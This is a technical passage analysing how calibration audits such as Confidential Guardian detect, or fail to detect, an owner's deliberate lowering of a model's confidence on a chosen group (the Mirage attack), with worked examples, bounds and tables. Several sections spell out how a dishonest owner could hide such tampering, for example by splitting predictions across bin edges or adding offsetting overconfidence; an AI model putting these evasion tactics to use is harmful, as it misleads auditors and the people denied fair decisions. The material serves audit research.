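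They did not test a detector on the regression model. ECE does not apply directly because the model does not predict classes, but an auditor could still compare the stated uncertainty with the actual errors. The obvious way is to count how many outcomes fall inside their predictions' 95% intervals. If the model states its uncertainty accurately and its errors are normally distributed, about 95% will. Inflating the variance widens the intervals and raises this share, but the share cannot exceed 100%, so the auditor would see an increase of at most about five percentage points.

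Standardised errors leave more room. The standardised error is the outcome minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{y - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

The average of $z^2$ should be 1, the validation target in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024). If an owner multiplies the standard deviation by $k$ without changing the mean, the average changes from 1 to $1/k^2$.

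| Standard deviation multiplied by | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Average squared standardised error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 95% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.03 |

The difference matters most when the auditor has few examples. With 50 from the region, an honest model's intervals would contain all 50 outcomes about 8% of the time, so full coverage is weak evidence of tampering. The average of $z^2$ over 50 examples from an honest model has a standard deviation of 0.2 around 1, again assuming normal errors. A value of 0.44 would be almost three standard deviations below 1, and 0.03 would be nearly five.

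Real errors are often not normally distributed. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) warns that this makes the usual chi-squared test of standardised errors unreliable. It instead uses bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies.

Averaging $z^2$ over the whole dataset would also hide a small miscalibrated region. If 2% of the examples had a $z^2$ near 0 and the rest averaged 1, the overall average would be about 0.98. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) describes a method, introduced by Pernot, that sorts predictions into bins by their stated uncertainty and compares the variance of $z$ in each bin with 1. Values below 1 indicate overstated uncertainty, and values above 1 indicate understated uncertainty. This method would suit the artificial example well. The true noise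 never has a standard deviation above 1.0, so predictions with a stated standard deviation near 2 would fall in their own bin, much as the willows do in the reliability diagram.

A weakness of the regression attack could obscure this signal. The target for classifiers favours the true class, but the variance penalty used in regression does not keep the predicted mean accurate. If the mean drifted by 2 units inside the region, the average of $z^2$ would return to about 1 and the uncertainty would look justified. An auditor who measured accuracy in the region would still find the problem, because the predictions would be visibly wrong.

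### What the check takes for granted

The check assumes that the model was calibrated before anyone tampered with it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and say that auditors must make sure deployed models are properly calibrated. In their experiments, the owner calibrated the models with temperature scaling, but the two image models still had an ECE of almost 0.07 before the attack. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 only from 0.052 to 0.045. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, so it cannot correct a region whose miscalibration differs from the rest.

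Earlier miscalibration can hide tampering as well as look like it. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.10 on self-employed applicants, so its regional gap is −0.10. If the owner lowers its confidence on them by 0.30, the gap becomes +0.20 instead of +0.30. Lowering it by 0.10 would leave the model perfectly calibrated on these applicants, and no calibration check could distinguish that change from an honest correction. The owner in the experiments calibrated the model before tampering with it, which a dishonest owner has little reason to do.

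The reference dataset must also contain enough examples from the tampered region. If it contains none, no tampered prediction enters any bin. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection weakened as they removed examples from the region. In their main experiments, the reference data came from the same distribution as the data used for the attack, so every region appeared in its full proportion. An auditor who has to collect reference data without knowing which people the owner picked can't be sure of covering the tampered region as well.

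## The case that pooled calibration measures miss local errors

An auditor can miss the tampering even with plenty of examples from the tampered region. A reliability diagram groups applicants by confidence, so applicants from the region share bins with applicants from elsewhere. If the model is underconfident about the region and overconfident about the others in the bin, the two errors offset each other. The ECE formula takes the absolute value of each bin's error, which stops errors from cancelling between bins but not within a bin.

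### Opposite errors in one bin

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.60. Thirty come from a tampered region where it is right 94% of the time. The other 70 are ordinary predictions, and it is right only about 45% of the time on those.

| Predictions | Number | Right, on average | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered region | 30 | 28.2 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
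| Ordinary | 70 | 31.5 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Whole bin | 100 | 59.7 | 0.597 | −0.003 |

The bin error is 0.003, which would pass any alpha an auditor is likely to choose. Separate reliability diagrams for the region and for everybody else would reveal the problem. At a confidence of 0.60, one would have a point at 0.94 and the other a point at 0.45.

This flaw led Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to develop their miscalibration field. Ao and colleagues also warn that a bin containing both overconfident and underconfident predictions can look much better calibrated than it is, a point they credit to a 2019 paper by Nixon and colleagues.

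If tampered predictions make up a share $s$ of the bin, then

$$\text{acc} - \text{conf} = s \times \text{gap}_{\text{tampered}} + (1-s) \times \text{gap}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The result is 0 when the ordinary predictions are overconfident by $s/(1-s)$ times the tampered gap. In the example, that is 0.43 × 0.34, or about 0.15.

### What cancellation requires

Mirage only lowers confidence, so the overconfidence needed to hide it must come from other predictions in the same bin, and sometimes there are too few of them. The willows in the CIFAR-100 experiment had a target confidence of 0.19 and an accuracy of 0.92. If they make up more than 0.19/0.92, or 21%, of their bin, the bin's accuracy is above 0.19 even if every other prediction in it is wrong. Their share was probably around 80%, so cancellation could not have hidden them.

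The 70 ordinary predictions in the example do worse than a coin toss, which is unusual for a two-class model. At a confidence of 0.60, such a model's ordinary predictions can therefore hardly be overconfident by more than 0.10. But the errors don't have to cancel completely for the bin error to fall below alpha. In the Credit experiment, tampered predictions made up about 34% of the bin and the bin error was 0.114. If the other 66% had been overconfident by 0.10, the bin error would have been about 0.114 − 0.066 = 0.048, just under an alpha of 0.05.

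Whether the ordinary predictions are overconfident depends on the model. Ao and colleagues found that nine of 13 models on ImageNet were underconfident by their class-weighted signed score. On smaller image datasets and text tasks, 16 of 17 combinations of model and dataset were overconfident. In an underconfident model, the ordinary predictions would add to Mirage's bin error instead of offsetting it. Rabanser and colleagues calibrated their models before tampering with them, which left less overconfidence to offset Mirage's error.

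An owner could also create the overconfidence on purpose. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.75 and the model has a group of hard cases whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.50. Raising their confidence to 0.60 makes them overconfident by 0.10. They stay below the threshold and still go to manual review, so the lender loses nothing. Mirage does not do this, so its high bin errors don't show that the check would catch an owner who did.

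### Calibration within every group

The auditor could respond by drawing a separate reliability diagram for self-employed applicants, but an owner can get around that too. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender can assign everyone in a community its average probability. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the community but understates the creditworthiness of its most creditworthy members.

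Tampering with confidence can also go unnoticed when opposite errors cancel within a group. Suppose a lender has 100 self-employed applicants, and the model's predictions are correct for 90% of one half and 50% of the other. If the model gives all of them a confidence of 0.70, it is correct for 70 of the 100, so the regional gap is 0 and their reliability diagram shows perfect calibration. All 100 fall below the threshold of 0.75 and go to manual review, including the 50 for whom the model is 90% accurate. Only a separate diagram for those 50 would show the gap of +0.20 between their accuracy and confidence.

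Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group of a stated collection $\mathcal{C}$. They define it for the probability of an event, such as repayment. If the event is that the model's prediction is right, the condition becomes

$$\bigl|\text{acc}(S_v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every confidence } v,$$

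where $S_v$ is the set of members of $S$ who receive confidence $v$. The groups may overlap. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some confidence values will have very few members.

The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is the borrowers who later repaid, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated on them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups above a minimum size that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Such a collection would cover the tampered region in the Credit experiment, which combines three attributes. It would not cover willows unless someone had labelled the photographs by species, because no simple rule about pixels identifies a willow.

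### The cost of checking many groups

Even a short list of attributes produces many groups. If a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 9,120 possible groups defined by the values of three facts. Some of these groups will look miscalibrated by chance, even if no one has tampered with the model.

The number of examples an auditor needs in each group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, going from one group to 9,120 multiplies that number by about 3.5 if the overall chance of error is held at 5%.

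Gaps between outcomes and predictions vary more by chance in small groups, so comparing raw gaps would tend to single those groups out. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this. For each group, it finds the range of predicted probabilities over which the accumulated difference between outcomes and predictions is largest. It then divides that difference by the standard deviation expected for a calibrated model and reports the largest result across all groups. When Guy and colleagues left out the division, the measure became noisy. *MCGrad* (2025) uses a similar measure and stresses that the size of a miscalibration is separate from the strength of the evidence for it.

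A check of this kind would work well on the Credit data. The reference dataset has about 194 people from the tampered region. With a confidence of 0.60, the standard deviation of their regional gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{194}} \approx 0.035.$$

The gap of 0.34 is more than nine standard deviations from 0. If the model were calibrated, the largest chance deviation among 9,120 groups would typically be about four standard deviations. Overconfident predictions elsewhere in the bin would not affect this result, because they belong to people outside the group.

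That calculation assumes the auditor has listed the right group. Guy and colleagues also describe a way to generate groups automatically. The program starts with everybody, picks an attribute at random, splits the people at that attribute's median and keeps one half at random. It repeats this until about ten people remain, and saves the group from every stage. The median age and credit score will rarely match the owner's cut-offs, but some of the generated groups should overlap heavily with the tampered region.

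Checking groups one by one is impractical when the collection is very large. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to measure the multicalibration error of someone else's model. Instead of listing the groups, the regulator uses a search routine that finds the group scoring highest on given weights. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can estimate the error to within a small constant factor for every collection, even if the search routine is fast.

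Okoroafor's exact method needs $2^m$ searches for a model with $m$ distinct confidence values. Ten values take 1,024 searches, which is manageable, but 50 would take about $10^{15}$. An auditor looking for Mirage can instead use a related quantity, the swap multicalibration error, which lets the worst group differ from one confidence value to the next. It needs only $2m$ searches, or 20 for ten values, and is enough to look for Mirage because Mirage concentrates its effect around one confidence value.

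Honest owners also need more data to achieve multicalibration than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that training a model to a multicalibration error of $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^3$ examples, compared with $1/\alpha^2$ for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. The higher rate applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, the rate is $1/\alpha^2$ again, so the owner needs much less data if the auditor names only a few groups.

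### Finding regions without a list

Slice-discovery methods, which search for groups on which a model performs badly, may miss a tampered region. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that these methods typically look for high error rates or high loss, a penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability. A tampered region has a low error rate, and its loss may not stand out either. At a confidence of 0.60 in a two-class model, the average logarithmic loss is 0.54 for tampered predictions that are right 94% of the time and 0.67 for untampered ones that are right 60% of the time, so a search for high loss would flag the untampered hard cases first.

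Other methods measure calibration around each input. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) describes the local calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among similar inputs in the same bin, giving closer inputs more weight. The largest value over all inputs is the maximum local calibration error. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) argues for binning by both predicted probability and input, because ordinary data dominates any measure taken over a whole test set. These methods need a useful definition of similarity. If the definition groups willows with oaks and maples, averaging over neighbours will dilute the error on willows.

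Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a neural network to learn the similarity instead. To estimate the miscalibration field (the expected gap at each input), they start with the residual of each prediction,

$$r_i = c_i - \hat{p}_i,$$

the same difference that the regional gap averages. A single residual is mostly noise. The network $\phi$ therefore turns each input into a list of numbers, a position in a new space, and the method averages the residuals of inputs that are close together there:

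$$\hat{\delta}(x_i) = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for inputs at the same position and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. A positive $\hat{\delta}$ means underconfidence.

Training adjusts the network to make the average of $\hat{\delta}^2$ as large as possible. The bin of 100 predictions shows why this separates opposite errors. If the network puts all 100 at one position, every estimate is −0.003 and the average square is almost 0. If it puts the 30 tampered predictions at one position and the 70 ordinary ones at another, the average square is

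$$0.3 \times 0.34^2 + 0.7 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.05.$$

The network could score even higher by giving every prediction its own position. Each estimate would then equal a single residual, +0.40 or −0.60. The average squared estimate would be 0.24, but this would reflect only noise. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise small neighbourhoods. They sum the weights around each input, and if the total $m_i$ is below 20, they subtract $\lambda(20 - m_i)^2$ from that input's contribution, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

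They choose $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ by adding the estimated field to the model's confidence and checking how much this improves its predictions on separate validation data. For the final test, the neighbours come only from the training data, so an input's own outcome never affects its estimate.

The first test of the method used artificial data with a known field. The data had 10,000 points in three clusters, and the model was underconfident on one, overconfident on another and calibrated on the third. At a confidence of 0.60, the true probabilities in the three clusters were about 0.80, 0.36 and 0.60. The reliability diagram for all the data looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on test data, although the network was not given the cluster labels. In another experiment, with a smoothly varying field, the estimates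 were less accurate mainly where the miscalibration was weak and changed direction over short distances.

### Twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: general multiple-choice questions (MMLU), harder ones (MMLU-Pro), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and human preferences between two responses (HH-RLHF). For the multiple-choice questions, the confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. For HH-RLHF, it was the model's estimate of the probability that people preferred the first response.

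One slice of the test data contained the examples whose estimated field was above 0.05, and another contained those whose estimated field was below −0.05. A smoothed version of ECE measured calibration in each slice. The worst-slice gap is the error in the worse slice minus the error over the whole test set. This gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, and in those 18 the worse slice held 41% of the test examples on average.

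The labels that came with the data did not always reveal these slices. HH-RLHF divides its examples into "helpful" and "harmless", but neither category showed the opposing errors that the method found for Qwen3-8B, so an auditor who checked only those categories would have missed them.

A search for badly calibrated slices can find some by chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the process on six of the pairs after shuffling the training and validation labels. The real gap was larger than the shuffled one in all six. On three, the average gap after shuffling was essentially 0, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF it was 0.063, against a real gap of 0.135. A gap of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence on its own for some pairs. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling also breaks the link between confidence and correctness, so the method may then just be sorting examples by confidence.

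As far as the study indicates, nobody had tampered with these models. The results support the claim that ordinary models can have large regions with opposite errors, which are needed for errors to cancel in a pooled measure, but they do not show that the method would find a region an owner had chosen to tamper with.

### Small regions

A tampered region may be much smaller than the slices in that study. Willows made up 1% of the CIFAR-100 data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained their network on batches of 1,024 examples, and a batch that size would contain about ten willows. Even if the network put all ten at the same position, their combined weight would be 10, half the minimum of 20.

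The penalty discourages such small neighbourhoods but still allows them. Suppose the gap on willows is 0.73, as Mirage's target implies. Keeping the willows separate contributes $0.01 \times 0.73^2$, or about 0.0053, to the average square. Mixing them with an equal number of calibrated photographs halves the estimate to about 0.37 and reduces the contribution to about 0.0027. Separating them gains 0.0026 but adds a penalty of $\lambda \times 0.01 \times 10^2$, which equals $\lambda$. In the artificial experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar got their most stable results with $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01. The network should keep the willows separate at 0.001 but mix them at 0.01.

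An estimate of 0.37 would still be hard to overlook, so the minimum neighbourhood size alone would not hide the willows. The minimum would be a bigger problem for a region with 0.1% of the data, or about one example per batch. Averaging that example with 19 calibrated neighbours would reduce a gap of 0.73 to 0.04, below the 0.05 cut-off for a slice. These figures also assume that the network learns to group the region together. If it scatters willows among other trees, the gap will be diluted further.

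The one very small slice that the study reports is not good evidence that the method can find such regions. For a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, the worse slice held 0.7% of the test data and had a gap of 0.11. The test data were a tenth of the benchmark's roughly 12,000 questions, so the slice contained only about eight questions. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) also warns that averages over neighbours can be noticeably biased when data are limited.

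*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) comes closer to a test on a tampered model. It starts with artificial data whose true probabilities are known, then distorts the model's probabilities differently in each region. Using the outcomes of nearby examples improved calibration more than a single global correction did. However, the aim was to correct the probabilities, not to detect who or what had distorted them, and the distortions did not target one small group.

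An auditor would also need inputs for the network. For the language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used each model's internal representation of the question. Confidential Guardian keeps the model secret, so its auditor would not have this. The auditor could instead use applicants' recorded attributes, or represent photographs with a separate public model, but would then depend on that representation to distinguish the people or images the owner picked from the rest.

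## How far calibration error moves when a region is tampered with

An auditor with enough examples from the tampered region still has to know how large a change to expect. In the three-bin example, the lender moved 40 of the 1,000 predictions, 38 of them right, from a confidence of 0.95 to 0.55. The regional gap is then 0.40, the bin error 0.114 and ECE 0.016.

The size of the bin affects the bin error but cancels out of ECE, because 0.40 × 40/140 × 140/1,000 equals 0.40 × 0.04. The rise in ECE therefore depends only on the region's gap and its share of the data. If the auditor added 9,000 well-calibrated predictions at 0.95 to the reference dataset, the bin error would still be 0.114, but ECE would drop to 0.0016.

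### A limit on the change in ECE

Call a bin's surplus the number of correct predictions in it minus the sum of its confidences. ECE is the sum of the surpluses, ignoring their signs, divided by the number of predictions. When an owner tampers with a region, its predictions leave some bins and enter others. This changes each bin's surplus by the amount the region's predictions contribute there, and the absolute value cannot change by more than that amount. It follows that

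$$\bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{after}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{before}}\bigr| \le q\,(g_{\text{before}} + g_{\text{after}}),$$

where $q$ is the region's share of the reference data and $g$ is its average absolute gap, measured bin by bin on the region's examples alone. If the region's bins all err in the same direction, $g$ is simply the size of the regional gap. The lender's 40 applicants had a gap of 0 before the tampering and 0.40 after it, so the limit is 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016, which the example reaches exactly.

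A region with a new gap of 0.40 and no earlier gap must therefore hold at least 2.5% of the data to raise ECE by 0.01. No gap can exceed 1, so the change is at most $2q$, which gave the ceiling of 0.02 for the willows. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves a similar limit for filters that screen out malicious inputs. If a filter confidently misses $m$ attacks, they add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE of $N$ predictions.

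### The limit and the published results

The next table applies the limit to the five main experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. The fifth column, which they do not report, multiplies the region's share by the gap that Mirage's target implies. This is the largest possible rise in ECE if the region was calibrated beforehand and nothing changed outside it.

| Data | Region's share | Implied regional gap | Reported bin error | Largest rise from the region | Reported rise in ECE |
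|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 5.31% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Adult | 8.39% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The bin errors are smaller than the regional gaps because the bins also contain ordinary predictions, which dilute the gaps. If those predictions are calibrated, the bin with the 100 willow images contains only about 25 other images, while the bin with the 194 tampered Credit applicants contains about 380 other applicants.

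Only the rise on Adult is within the limit. The rise on UTKFace exceeds it slightly, but an earlier gap of about 0.06 in the region would explain the excess, and that is plausible for a model that already had an ECE of 0.067. The other three rises are too large. Even if Mirage had pushed every confidence in the region down to the lowest possible value, $1/C$, the limits would be only 0.035 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.009 for both Credit and CIFAR-100. An earlier gap cannot explain the rise on Credit either, because it would have to be 0.58, and a two-class model that is right 94% of the time cannot be underconfident by more than 0.44.

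The discrepancy is by far the largest on CIFAR-100. The likely explanation, as already mentioned, is that confidence changed on many other images too. The ECE calculation may also have given the willows more weight than their 1% share. Neither the paper nor Rabanser's thesis explains the rise. The README that Rabanser and colleagues published with their code lists the program that computes the calibration measures, but it does not give the number of bins or any weighting.

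The paper contains a hint that confidence also changed outside the tampered region. When Rabanser and colleagues removed every example of that region from the reference data, the models were still slightly underconfident. They suggest that points just outside the region also lose confidence, because a neural network's output varies smoothly from one input to the next. On CIFAR-100, though, the other 9,900 images would have to contribute about 0.109 of the rise, so their gaps would have to change by 0.11 on average, which is more than a slight change.

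A heavier weighting fits some of the numbers closely. If the willows counted for 16% of the data, their gap of 0.73 would add 0.117 to ECE, and the reported rise is 0.116. With epsilon at 0.50, the implied gap is 0.40, so the same weight would add 0.064, and the reported rise is 0.062. But with epsilon at 0.80, it would add 0.018, and the reported rise is only 0.002. Rabanser and colleagues also list 10,000 reference images with 1% in the region, which contradicts a weight of 16%, so the published figures do not settle the question.

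If a region is calibrated to begin with and the owner tampers only with the model's confidence there, ECE rises only slightly. Tampering with willow images in CIFAR-100 would raise it from 0.066 to at most about 0.073, and the same kind of tampering on Credit would raise it from 0.009 to at most about 0.017.

### Weaker tampering

An owner can also make tampering harder to detect by raising epsilon, which brings the target confidence closer to the accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack on each dataset with epsilon at 0.50 and 0.80. In the next table, the first number in each group comes from the main experiment (where epsilon was 0.15, except for 0.20 on Credit and 0.10 on Adult), the second from an epsilon of 0.50 and the third from 0.80. The overlap measures how much the confidences inside the region coincide with those outside it, from 0, where a threshold could separate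 the two groups completely, to 1, where it could not separate them at all.

| Data | Untampered ECE | ECE after tampering | Bin error at the target | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.033 | 0.091, 0.059, 0.042 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.13, 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182, 0.128, 0.068 | 0.58, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.16, 0.26 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173, 0.110, 0.083 | 0.33, 0.22, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.56, 0.91 |
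| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029, 0.020, 0.015 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.28, 0.49 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023, 0.020, 0.016 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.26, 0.54 |

On CIFAR-100, ECE falls from 0.1821 at the lowest epsilon to 0.0684 at the highest, almost the same as the untampered model's 0.0662. An auditor who looked only at ECE would have no reason to suspect the model with the highest epsilon. But the overlap between willows and other images rises from 0.05 to 0.26, so a threshold that catches the willows also catches more of the other images. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the hardest settings to detect are also the least useful to the owner.

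The abstention threshold supports the paper's conclusion at the top of the range. With 20 classes and an epsilon of 0.80, the target confidence is 0.81. If the model abstains below 0.75, a typical willow image still gets an answer, so the tampering achieves little. To make the model abstain on these images, the owner would have to raise the threshold above 0.81, which would also send many untampered images to review.

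The trade-off is worse for the auditor in the middle of the range, where an owner who gives up a little selectivity can remove most of the signal in the reliability diagram. At an epsilon of 0.50, the target confidence is about 0.53, still far below a threshold of 0.75. The overlap is only 0.16, so the owner can still single out the willows fairly well, but the bin error has fallen from 0.58 to 0.16. The fall comes partly from the smaller gap and partly from the larger number of ordinary predictions around a confidence of 0.53.

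On the less accurate models, a high epsilon can even reverse the direction of the error. The model is right about 76% of the time in the Adult region. The target confidence there is 0.75 at an epsilon of 0.50 and 0.90 at 0.80, so a model that reached its target would be calibrated in the first case and overconfident by 0.14 in the second. In general, Mirage aims for underconfidence only when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{C \times \text{acc}(R) - 1}{C - 1},$$

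which is about 0.52 for Adult and 0.58 for UTKFace. The bin errors at 0.80 on these two datasets are therefore not evidence that an auditor can detect lowered confidence at that setting. They may reflect raised confidence or errors that the model already had.

### Choosing alpha

The auditor must choose alpha to turn these measurements into a decision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that perfect calibration is rare and give 0.01 to 0.03 as an example of a realistic ECE range. We can test that range with their own results. In the next table, "separates" means the untampered model passes and the tampered one fails.

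| Data | ECE untampered | ECE tampered | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.02 | Tolerance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | both fail | both fail | both fail |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | both fail | both fail | both fail |
| UTKFace | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | both fail | both fail | both fail |
| Credit | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | separates | separates | both pass |
| Adult | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | both fail | separates | both pass |

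At a tolerance of 0.03, the test does not separate the tampered model from the untampered one on any dataset. Three untampered models fail, and the tampered Credit and Adult models pass. No single tolerance would work for all five datasets, because it would have to be at least 0.0671 for the untampered UTKFace model to pass and below 0.0234 for the tampered Adult model to fail.

Confidential Guardian applies alpha to each bin, not to ECE, so the suggested range does not carry over directly. All five tampered models would fail a per-bin test at 0.03, since the smallest of their errors at the target is 0.0916. The untampered Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models would fail too, because their ECEs are above 0.03 and a model's largest bin error is never smaller than its ECE. An alpha of 0.08, for example, would catch all five tampered models, but it would clear the untampered ones only if none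 of their bin errors exceeded 0.08, and the paper does not give those errors.

Comparing ECE with a baseline works better than using a fixed tolerance. In the main experiments, tampering multiplied ECE by 2.1 to 3.1, so flagging any model whose ECE more than doubled would have caught all five tampered models and none of the originals. At an epsilon of 0.50, the same rule would have caught only the Credit model, and at 0.80 it would have caught none.

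A baseline is hard to find. Only the owner has the untampered version of the model, if one exists, and a dishonest owner could supply a badly calibrated model for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that the auditor first measure the typical calibration error on representative datasets after temperature scaling, then adjust the tolerance for the difficulty of the data, any industry rules and the results on other reference datasets. They also suggest that a looser tolerance may be reasonable where some classes are rare. That is sensible for an untampered model, but it could make tampering with a minority easier to hide.

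Published results on other models provide a rough baseline. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimated calibration errors for 176 two-class models trained on tabular data in *V-ECE*. In the benchmark they built from those models, the median true error was 0.012, close to the untampered ECE on Credit and Adult. However, the errors across all 176 models spanned two orders of magnitude. An error of 0.03 in a two-class model is above the typical value but not unusual enough to be convincing evidence of tampering.

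### Errors that chance produces

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.90 on 28 examples in one bin. That is the average number per bin if an auditor divides the 420 reference examples of the Gaussian mixture among 15 bins. The model should get 25.2 of the 28 right, which is impossible, so even the closest result leaves a small gap. The standard deviation of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{28}} \approx 0.057,$$

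and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times as large, or 0.045. Chance alone therefore produces an error above the suggested tolerance.

With an alpha of 0.05, this one calibrated bin would raise a false alarm about 36% of the time. Five bins with the same variability would raise at least one false alarm 89% of the time. More data helps, but slowly, because the average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 280 examples in the bin, the average gap would still be about 0.014.

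Chance errors do not cancel in ECE because the formula takes absolute values. For a calibrated model with accuracy $a$, whose $n$ predictions fall into $M$ bins, the expected ECE can be as high as about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Rabanser and colleagues do not state how many bins they used, but 15 equal-width bins are a common choice. A two-class model would use only the upper eight, because its confidence is never below 0.5. With these bins, chance could produce an ECE of up to 0.007 on Credit and 0.008 on Adult, which is most of the 0.0094 and 0.0109 that they measured before the tampering. On CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, chance could produce at most about 0.011 and 0.022, but they measured 0.066 and 0.067, so the two image models must have been miscalibrated before anyone tampered with them.

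This upward bias is largest in relative terms when the model is well calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias of every measure it tested grew as the true error fell. This happens because any deviation in a calibrated bin counts as an error, while chance is as likely to reduce the gap in a badly calibrated bin as to increase it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the size of the overestimate can differ between models. A comparison with a baseline can therefore mislead, especially if the auditor measured the two models on different numbers of examples.

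### The number and position of the bins

Fewer bins would reduce the chance errors, since each bin would hold more examples. But wide bins mix predictions with different confidences, and errors within a bin can cancel. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) notes that, apart from chance, the error after binning is never larger than the true error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) splits the total bias of ECE into a binning bias and a statistical bias from the limited sample. Changing the number of bins to reduce one usually increases the other.

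The lender's tampered model shows the effect on detection. Suppose the 100 ordinary predictions in the bottom bin are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.60, while the 40 tampered ones are all at 0.55. The auditor could use a narrow bin around 0.55, keep the original bin or merge it with the next one.

| Bin | Predictions | Right | Bin error | Surplus of correct predictions | Standard deviation by chance | Surplus in standard deviations |
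|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 to 0.56 | 60 | 49 | 0.27 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 140 | 93 | 0.11 | 16 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 440 | 318 | 0.04 | 16 | 9.5 | 1.7 |

The tampering produces the same surplus of 16 correct predictions in every row, and ECE is 0.016 each time. But the bin error ranges from 0.27 to 0.04, so the widest bin would pass with an alpha of 0.05. The surplus is also easiest to distinguish from chance in the narrowest bin. This advantage depends on the tampered confidences being close together. If they were scattered between 0.50 and 0.60, a narrow bin would contain only a few of them. The auditor would also need many narrow bins to cover the whole range, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

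The position of the bin edges also affects the bin error. If the 40 tampered predictions straddled an edge, with 20 on each side and 100 ordinary predictions in each bin, both bin errors would be about 0.40 × 20/120 = 0.067 instead of 0.114. This could happen by accident on Credit, where Mirage's target of 0.60 is the edge between two of ten equal-width bins. An owner could also arrange it deliberately, because Confidential Guardian makes the number of bins public and gives them all the same width.

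Giving every bin the same number of predictions avoids nearly empty bins, but it can dilute a small tampered region. If an auditor sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images into 15 such bins, each would hold about 667. The 100 willows would make up 15% of the lowest bin. If the other images in that bin were calibrated, its error would be 0.73 × 0.15, or about 0.11, compared with the reported error of 0.58 at the target.

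### Better estimates of calibration error

One remedy is to subtract the error that chance would produce. This is simplest for a squared gap. In a calibrated bin with $n_m$ predictions and accuracy $a_m$, the average squared gap is about $a_m(1-a_m)/n_m$. A debiased estimator therefore uses

$$\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{n_m - 1}.$$

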